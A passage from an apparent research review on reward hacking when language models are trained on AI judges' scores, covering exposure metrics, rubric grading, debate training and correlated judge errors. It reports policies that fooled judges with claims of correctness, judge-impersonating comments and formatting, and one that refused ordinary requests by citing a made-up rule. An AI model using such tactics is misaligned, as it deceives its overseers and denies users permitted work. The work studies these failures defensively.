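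Wang's runs on school mathematics followed the same pattern. With the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's test answers rose from 68% to 100%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With the strongest judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58%, and accuracy was the same at the end as at the start.

### Which flaw a policy finds

A judge may have many flaws, but a policy can learn to exploit only those it comes across. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin define exposure as the rate at which the policy produces a pattern times the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of rollouts per step gives the expected number of rewarded examples of the pattern in each step.

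One study tested 14 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, including stray symbols, opening phrases with nothing after them, claims to be correct without any working, and text made to look like an instruction to the grader. Some judges accepted such answers even though they had the correct answer for comparison.

Here are the figures for two patterns in one of the runs, which had 256 rollouts per step:

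| Pattern | Policy's rate | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to be correct on the writer's authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Claim that a proof exists, without the proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |

The judge is more easily misled by claims of proof than by claims of authority, but the policy earned more rewards from claims of authority and exploited them first.

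The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore seeded them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. Across three starting policies, every pattern appeared at every rate, so a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled a judge.

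The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. In 12 of these runs, the policy learned to exploit a pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest production rate in only two.

Those 12 runs shared three starting policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would. Six further runs each had their own starting policy and only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and one of its two factors predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs. In another four runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three.

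Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate alone in predicting whether a policy would exploit a given pattern at all. It scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate scored 0.937, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

### Why hard problems matter

In the main runs, exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and not on easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven.

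One possible reason is that GRPO gives an exploit about 2.6 times as much weight on a hard problem as on an easy one. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the rollouts in a group of eight, each accepted rollout gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). The judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the rollouts on hard problems, for an advantage of about 1.9, and nearly two thirds on easy problems, for an advantage of about 0.7. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

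By the same arithmetic, a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. In the blocked run where the prediction from exposure was wrong, the judge accepted 30% of answers with the predicted pattern and 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first. Once that pattern appears in most rollouts, another can replace it only if the policy still produces the new pattern and the judge accepts it more often than the first. In all six runs with a later exploit, the later pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one.

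### Measuring exposure before training

A developer can check for such flaws before training starts:

1. Sample answers from the starting policy and count how often each known pattern appears. The researchers used 4,000 samples per set of problems, about 5% of the answers in one training run.
2. Give the judge each pattern on many problems and record how often it accepts it. They used 471 problems.
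3. Multiply the two rates by the number of rollouts per step.
4. Compare the judge's acceptance of each pattern with its acceptance of the policy's ordinary answers.

In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited. Of the 13 seeded runs on hard problems whose highest exposure reached 1.92, 12 ended in exploitation. The 1.92 figure applies to these settings and to runs of 300 steps.

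Exposure also explains why the policy exploited the more accurate judge more often in the first section's comparison. That judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the less accurate judge accepted the same two on 13% and 37%.

Wang's results suggest caution. The answers that fooled those judges were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake, such as correct steps followed by a wrong sum, which a list of known patterns wouldn't include. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong before training were also generally fooled less deeply, which seems to contradict the finding that accuracy predicts little. This may be because both policies in that experiment already wrote many wrong solutions, so how deeply a judge was fooled depended mostly on its own error rate.

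Wang also used some of the judges to choose a predictor from eight candidates, then tested it on three others. It predicted no better than the judges' initial accuracy did, though three judges are too few for a firm conclusion.

### What this implies for a diversity judge

Lyu and colleagues studied only judges of correctness, so applying exposure to a judge of diversity is an inference. For a diversity judge, the error that corresponds to accepting a wrong answer is counting one approach as two. Exposure would then be the rate at which the policy writes a correct solution with some superficial feature, times the rate at which the judge mistakes that feature for a new approach.

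Such features don't need to be seeded, because ordinary solutions already vary in notation, formatting and final checks. These differences misled Lee and colleagues' judge in early trials. Suppose 5% of rollouts are correct and end with a check, and the judge wrongly treats one in ten of these as distinct. With 1,024 rollouts per step, it would give about five mistaken bonuses each time.

Difficulty would probably have the opposite effect. The diversity bonus matters most when every rollout is correct, so a wrongly separated solution would gain most on easy problems.

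A diversity exploit would also not spread to every solution. If every solution ended with a check, the check would no longer distinguish any of them. The bonus instead favours including the check in half the solutions. The training judge would then count two approaches where an accurate external judge would count one. One false extra approach on about a third of the problems would be enough to produce the 0.32 shift in the judge gap between plain GRPO and the Sqrt run.

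Selection on ordinary errors fits the results less well. It predicts that the external judge's scores should improve less over plain GRPO than the training judge's. With Sqrt+prior, however, only the training judge's scores improved, while GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches than under plain GRPO. If GPT-5.2's count is right, the bonus must have made the policy rely on fewer approaches, possibly because a real alternative often leads to a wrong answer and earns nothing, while a reworded version of the usual method is almost always correct and can still earn the bonus.

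## Does the same gap appear when judges reward quality?

The same gap appeared in several experiments from 2026. Policies trained on a judge's ratings of quality kept scoring higher with that judge while an outside measure stalled or fell. Where the researchers had correct answers to compare with, the evidence is stronger than it is for diversity. The researchers also tested remedies, including better judges and an opponent that criticises the policy's answers.

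### Medical and science answers graded by rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The external judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three companies.

All the judges applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between their scores had to come from how they applied the criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had credited for the first time since the previous check. They then calculated how much of this new credit all three external judges rejected, weighting each criterion by its points. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

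| Subject and training judge | Judge's agreement with external judges before training | New credit that all three external judges rejected | Change in overall rating without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

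When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, most of the credit the policies gained late in training was therefore credit that no external judge would have given. The medical policy's score from GPT-4o-mini rose almost until the end of training, while its score from the external judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase in rejected credit, so small policy size does not explain it.

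The training judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer merely implied, and accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

### When the rubric leaves something out

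A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. In a test for this, the three external judges compared the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models made both comparisons, so the reversal came from their instructions.

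Without the rubric, the judges rated the trained policy's answers about one point higher for completeness but nearly one point lower for factual correctness and almost three points lower for conciseness. The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing symptoms that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every false claim it might make. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell slightly.

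Using the stronger judge more than halved the drop in overall rating but did not eliminate it. The researchers also graded the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell back to 0.277, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316. These scores support the finding about judges' mistakes, but they can't rule out problems with the rubrics, because HealthBench also gives most of its weight to things an answer should contain. When judges without a rubric compared answers to HealthBench prompts, they rated the trained policy's answers slightly below the original model's.

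The finding about rubrics is less certain than the one about judges' mistakes. In the rubric-free comparison, judges were told to count false claims and mark down padding, which probably favoured shorter answers. No people compared the two models' answers. The external judges had agreed fairly well with medical and science experts on individual criteria, but that check used answers from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies. Each of the four main training runs used only one seed.

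### A warning sign that needs no outside judge

Running three large external judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure that uses only the policy itself, called the self-internalization gap:

1. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions.
2. The researchers calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in view.
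3. They repeat the calculation without the rubric.
4. They subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to 0 means the policy would be more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. These answers are a useful target because even the untrained model does well when it can read the rubric. The external judges gave the medical answers it wrote this way 0.75, about twice the best score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without the rubric.

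In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the external judges' scores (0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, at about the time the external judges' scores peaked. GPT-4o-mini's own scores did not show this peak. In the medical runs, though, using them to choose when to stop would have lowered the external judges' scores by less than two points out of 100.

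The measure can't detect a bad rubric, because it only tests how closely the policy's usual answers resemble answers written to satisfy that rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Adding an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's scores with known answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training a model on a judge's scores. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The training judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems itself. It voted eight times on whether each solution had the right final answer, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers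 used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

The judge's reward kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

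In the debate version, the same policy plays two roles:

1. As the solver, it writes a solution.
2. As the critic, it reads the solution and argues that it is wrong.
3. The judge reads both texts and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
4. Training updates the policy in both roles.

Only the solver's first answer matters after training. The critic is meant to make wrong solutions less rewarding by pointing out errors the judge would miss.

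With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed roughly level. A policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge-only and answer-trained policies (2.1 of 4.7 points). The researchers consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and might continue training well past that point.

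The 45% figure is rough because it comes from three judge-only runs, four debate runs with slightly different settings and one run with correct answers. The debate runs also had a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch for the solver. Slower learning might itself delay reward hacking, which could explain some of the stability but less easily the higher peak.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

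The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward for longer ones, but they did not limit the critic's private reasoning in this way.

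The limit made the method work, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic sometimes used bold text and capitals or quibbled over a problem's wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critique helped, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge.

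Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster reward hacking than having it judge each solution separately. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

Gains in the judge's reward carried over from training problems to new ones better than gains in the reward for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. A policy that has learned to fool its judge may therefore score just as well on new questions, as long as the same judge grades them.

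### When the evaluation uses the same judge

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental example. Su was training several models with different mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. GPT-4o judged the model's answers and could see the correct ones. After about 400 steps, the model's measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of short factual questions, jumped from about 5% to 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump.

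SimpleQA was not used in training, but GPT-4o graded that test as well. Su therefore took a fixed sample of 150 questions and checked whether the model's responses at the end of training contained the correct answer or its main words. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses passed Su's check. Of those GPT-4o marked correct, 85% failed it. The starting model did no worse on this check, at 8.0%. Su doesn't explain why GPT-4o's figure for this sample was so far below the 95% on the training chart.

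Random grading errors were not the cause, because GPT-4o gave 95% to 97% of the responses the same grade in all five repeat gradings. The policy had started to write long responses with headings, bullet points and sections of "key context". To see whether the layout was misleading the judge, Su had GPT-4o and then GPT-5 reformat responses without changing their answers. GPT-4o then graded them again:

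| Policy and test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| HotpotQA-trained policy, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Starting model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA-trained policy, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The starting model gained in every case, as one would expect if layout influences the judge. The trained policy did worse in three of its four comparisons, which Su attributes to its responses already having the layout the judge favored most. That explanation doesn't fit the fourth comparison, where the policy gained ten points. The test also depends on the rewriting not changing the content of the answers, but a stronger model might have corrected some of them or made them vaguer.

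Su later replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt and has not seen the problem in many runs since. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the new prompt fixed it, because the problem had occurred in only one of 16 runs.

No gap between judges could appear here, because the training judge was also the evaluator. A different judge would have been a better check, but it might also have been fooled. Liu and colleagues found that some policies' outputs also fooled stronger judges that were not used in training.

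### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

A more accurate judge often gives better results in training, but not reliably. GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini and also trained better policies. In Wang's experiments, policies tended to fool more accurate judges less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of policy and judge. But small differences in accuracy can be misleading.

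In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies on medical and science questions. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge and the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator. In some runs the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in others it rated from 0 to 10 how well the answer met each one.

Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B but only three of eight with the smaller judge. Yet ratings made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy, and made the smaller judge more accurate in three of four.

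Ties help explain this. GRPO does not favor one answer over another when their rewards are equal. Suppose six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Fifteen of the 28 possible pairs are then tied, even if some of the six answers are better than others. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings.

Ties can't explain everything, because asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation gave the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, even though it increased ties with the smaller judge. Many of the differences between policies were also small compared with the variation between repeated runs. GPT-OSS-120B both helped set the labels used to measure judges' accuracy and graded the final policies, so the two measures were not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues also used different formulas to calculate accuracy for ratings and for true-or-false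 verdicts.

### Some errors matter more than others

A judge's accuracy counts every error equally, but errors can have very different effects on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors do no harm and a few can help. In the simplest version of their model, the push towards an answer equals its probability times its advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward.

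Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 in 30% of attempts, an excellent answer worth 1 in 1%, and worthless answers the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards the mediocre answer is 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.10, and the push towards the excellent answer is 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008. Training mostly reinforces the mediocre answer and may stall there for a long time. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, training reinforces only the excellent answer.

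The researchers also trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to stand in for true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then changed the accuracy measure to ignore some errors that their theory predicts are harmless. The revised measure was usually a better predictor of improvement, but still a weak one.

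A judge's accuracy is a better guide when the judge only chooses among finished answers. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicted how well those models selected the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

A judge's errors can do a lot of damage even when they are rare, if they all concern the same kind of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. In one setup with 750 training questions, a strict judge rejected 11 of Llama-3.1-8B's 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. On questions held out of training, the trained policy refused to name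 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still got 94% of them right.

To confirm the cause, the researchers held all the other verdicts constant and changed only those 12 by hand. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key, the share of refusals rose from 5% to 90%. The policy's overall accuracy and overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges were all uncertain about former states. By contrast, a judge's knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to new questions, where it corrected only about one answer in a hundred.

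### How diversity is different

Researchers can often check quality one answer at a time, against a known solution or a single criterion. Each check can reveal a specific mistake by the judge that anyone can confirm.

A count of approaches can't be checked that way, because it describes a whole set of solutions. Fully checking a set of 16, the size Lee and colleagues used for coverage, would mean comparing up to 120 pairs. The comparisons also have to be consistent, because if the first solution shares an approach with the second and the second with the third, all three belong in the same group. A mistaken verdict on one pair can therefore affect how to classify many other pairs.

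There is also no answer key for the number of approaches. Even a list of strategies prepared in advance needs a rule for when two strategies count as the same.

Some judgments of quality have no answer key either. The evidence that rubric training made medical answers worse overall also comes from disagreement between judges, or between verdicts from the same judges under different instructions. But experts could test that result by reading two answers to the same question and choosing the better one. Testing the 38% fall would require people to sort many solutions by a rule they often apply differently.

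## When does an external judge miss the problem too?

An external judge misses the problem when it makes the same mistakes as the training judge. In the earlier selection example, two judges agreed perfectly and both overstated the improvement. Language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

### A policy that fooled its reference judge

Liu and colleagues found a clear example of an external judge missing the problem. Their reference judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and their training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the training judges that reasoned before scoring had up to 8 billion parameters and learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. The training judges supplied the reward for three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200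 steps.

When the training judge scored directly, the external judge's scores revealed the problem. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their scores from the external judge, gpt-oss-120b, peaked and then fell. A larger training judge generally delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

When the 4B and 8B training judges reasoned first, both scores rose. The score from gpt-oss-120b climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, as if the policies had learned something useful. The researchers then read about 100 outputs from one of them, a Llama policy, and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits. It cited a rule it had made up to fit the request, then praised its own refusal.

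The grading instructions already had safeguards against manipulation, because policies in early trials had produced similar outputs. Liu and colleagues added rules against this particular pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

GPT-4.1 was also fooled when the researchers used it as the judge on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, whose training judge compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Among other tactics, it invented extra requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

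This was a harder test than a second grading by gpt-oss-120b, since the prompts and the form of judging were also new. But OpenAI made both judges, so the result doesn't show that another company's model would have failed too. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 also did worse on the benchmark.

### Copying a judge's reasoning

The table compares four of the training judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on a fixed test, multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

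| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did gpt-oss-120b's scores expose reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, scores directly using gpt-oss-120b's rubrics | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, reasons, never trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Yes |
| 8B, reasons, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | No |

The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, so agreement can't explain the difference. Unlike the others, the last judge had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential for training policies that the reference judge will score highly.

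The same results could also mean that the smaller judge picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool one could fool both. The researchers didn't test this directly. If it is true, a model is a poor external judge for any training judge that learned from it, and it will detect less the more closely the training judge imitates it.

### A hidden answer check

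Liu and colleagues had no answer key, so they found the trick only by reading outputs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, which have known answers, so Zhou could measure how much the judges missed. A Qwen3-4B model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them itself. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. Neither the judging nor the training used the known answers.

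After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the policy's answers to test questions, up from 72%. Accuracy stayed at about 20%.

On a sample of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the original model accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. When Zhou based the reward on correctness instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

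Zhou then gave the same answers to judges that had played no part in the training. The table covers one of the three runs, the one in which the panel was hardest to fool. The figures for all answers are calculated from Zhou's published error rates and average accuracy:

| Judge | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 72% → 92% | 65% → 91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% → 93% | 76% → 92% |
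| Qwen3-14B | 65% → 80% | 57% → 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% → 58% | 48% → 57% |
| Panel (Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept) | 50% → 57% | 44% → 55% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% → 20% | |

A developer who chose Gemma as the external judge would have seen the improvement confirmed. The gap between Gemma and the training judge shrank from nine points to one, even though both overstated accuracy by more than 70 points. With Llama as the external judge, the gap would have nearly doubled, giving the developer a useful warning. But Llama also accepted more answers after training, although no more of them were correct.

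The panel rejected few of the wrong answers that Llama alone would have accepted. If the three judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training. All three accepted 55%, slightly less than Llama's 57%. The average over three runs was 65%.

Using the panel as the reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which supplied none of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Adding judges to the reward can therefore also lead external judges to accept a larger share of wrong answers.

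### Judging plausibility instead of correctness

According to Zhou, a judge without an answer key scores how plausible an answer looks. Training then makes wrong answers look more plausible, and other judges accept them because they rely on much the same signs of plausibility.

This account also limits how far a judge can overstate accuracy. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers it rejects:

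acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

Even if the judge accepts everything, the difference can't exceed 1 − a, so the judge can't overstate accuracy by as much when the policy is already right most of the time. In the run above, the difference is 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.80. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. In a test where the policy could reason, its accuracy started at 84% and the difference was only 0.09.

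The large gap therefore comes from an artificial setting, but similar errors appeared outside it. Zhou had a small Qwen model write programs with its normal reasoning, and about 30% passed when tests were run on them. Before any training on the judge's verdicts, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the failing programs, 2.4 times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

To test the explanation, Zhou changed how the judge reached its verdict. Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, but this barely helped, and it still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. With this change, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout.

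A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its rate of accepting wrong answers should be at most about 7%. The actual rate was 72%, which suggests that seeing the policy's answer influenced the judge. The comparison is imperfect because the second procedure also replaced the judge's opinion with a strict match.

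The remedy needs a judge that can solve the task. On the programming problems, the remedy made the smallest judge slightly worse. It also needs an answer to match, so it has no direct equivalent for essays or for counting approaches.

Only some runs go wrong. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

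### Different models, same mistakes

Judges from different companies often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

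The random baseline is low because it does not account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. But a policy might learn to write those tempting answers. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they counted a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. This may matter in training, where the policy is often weaker than its external judge.

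Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. The formula uses the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges from seven model families classified pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

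The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses.

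Mahmoud and colleagues used three external judges in their rubric experiments. If those judges' errors were as correlated as the errors in Kohli's panel, their agreement is still informative, but it counts as about 1.7 independent votes rather than three.

Newer models still have this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors too.

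On criteria rated on a scale, the judges agreed more with each other than with people. Most also gave lower ratings than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated conventions for using the scale could produce this pattern. Some of the shared error may therefore be shared strictness, which would affect GRPO less because it cancels within a group.

### Judges that favour their own family

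A judge may also favour text from particular models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges had a similar preference for answers from other models in their own family. They held the candidate fixed and varied the judge. Gemma's answers received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from judges in three other families, a difference of 8.4 points. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama.

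Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading. Qwen would look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Awuni and colleagues also found that judges gave more support to text they could predict more easily. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability caused it.

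*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own model families but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. The two studies used different models and methods, which may explain why their results for Llama differ.

Choosing an external judge from another model family helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores nine judges gave other models with how similar each model's mistakes were to the judge's own. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a stronger external judge may be more accurate without being more independent.

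### What a gap can and can't tell a developer

A widening gap is a warning, though it doesn't identify which judge is wrong. Finding no gap is weaker evidence.

How much weaker depends on how often the external judge notices reward hacking. Suppose that 20% of training runs involve reward hacking, and that a gap also appears in 10% of honest runs:

| Share of hacked runs in which a gap appears | Chance of hacking if there is a gap | Chance of hacking if there is no gap |
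|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 3% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 20% | 33% | 18% |

In the last row, finding no gap lowers the chance of hacking only from 20% to 18%. A pair of judges that shares many blind spots is close to that row. A developer usually doesn't know which row applies.

### Can GPT-5.2's coverage count as the truth?

In the diversity experiment, the gap between the two judges is a good reason to distrust the smaller loss that the Qwen judge reported, but GPT-5.2's figure of 38% could also be wrong.

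If GPT-5.2 shares some of the Qwen judge's weaknesses, it may also have counted superficial changes as new approaches, and the real loss would then be larger than 38%. If it instead merged too many of the trained policies' solutions, which its cautious instructions might have caused, the real loss would be smaller.

GPT-5.2 also helped to select the problems. Lee and colleagues tested its decisions on 50 problems with human labels. About 96% of the problems it approved had enough distinct approaches, and it approved 87% of the suitable ones. These results support the choice of problems, but using GPT-5.2 for selection also favours problems where it readily identifies several approaches. This may be one reason why it gave the base model a higher score than either Claude or the Qwen judge did.

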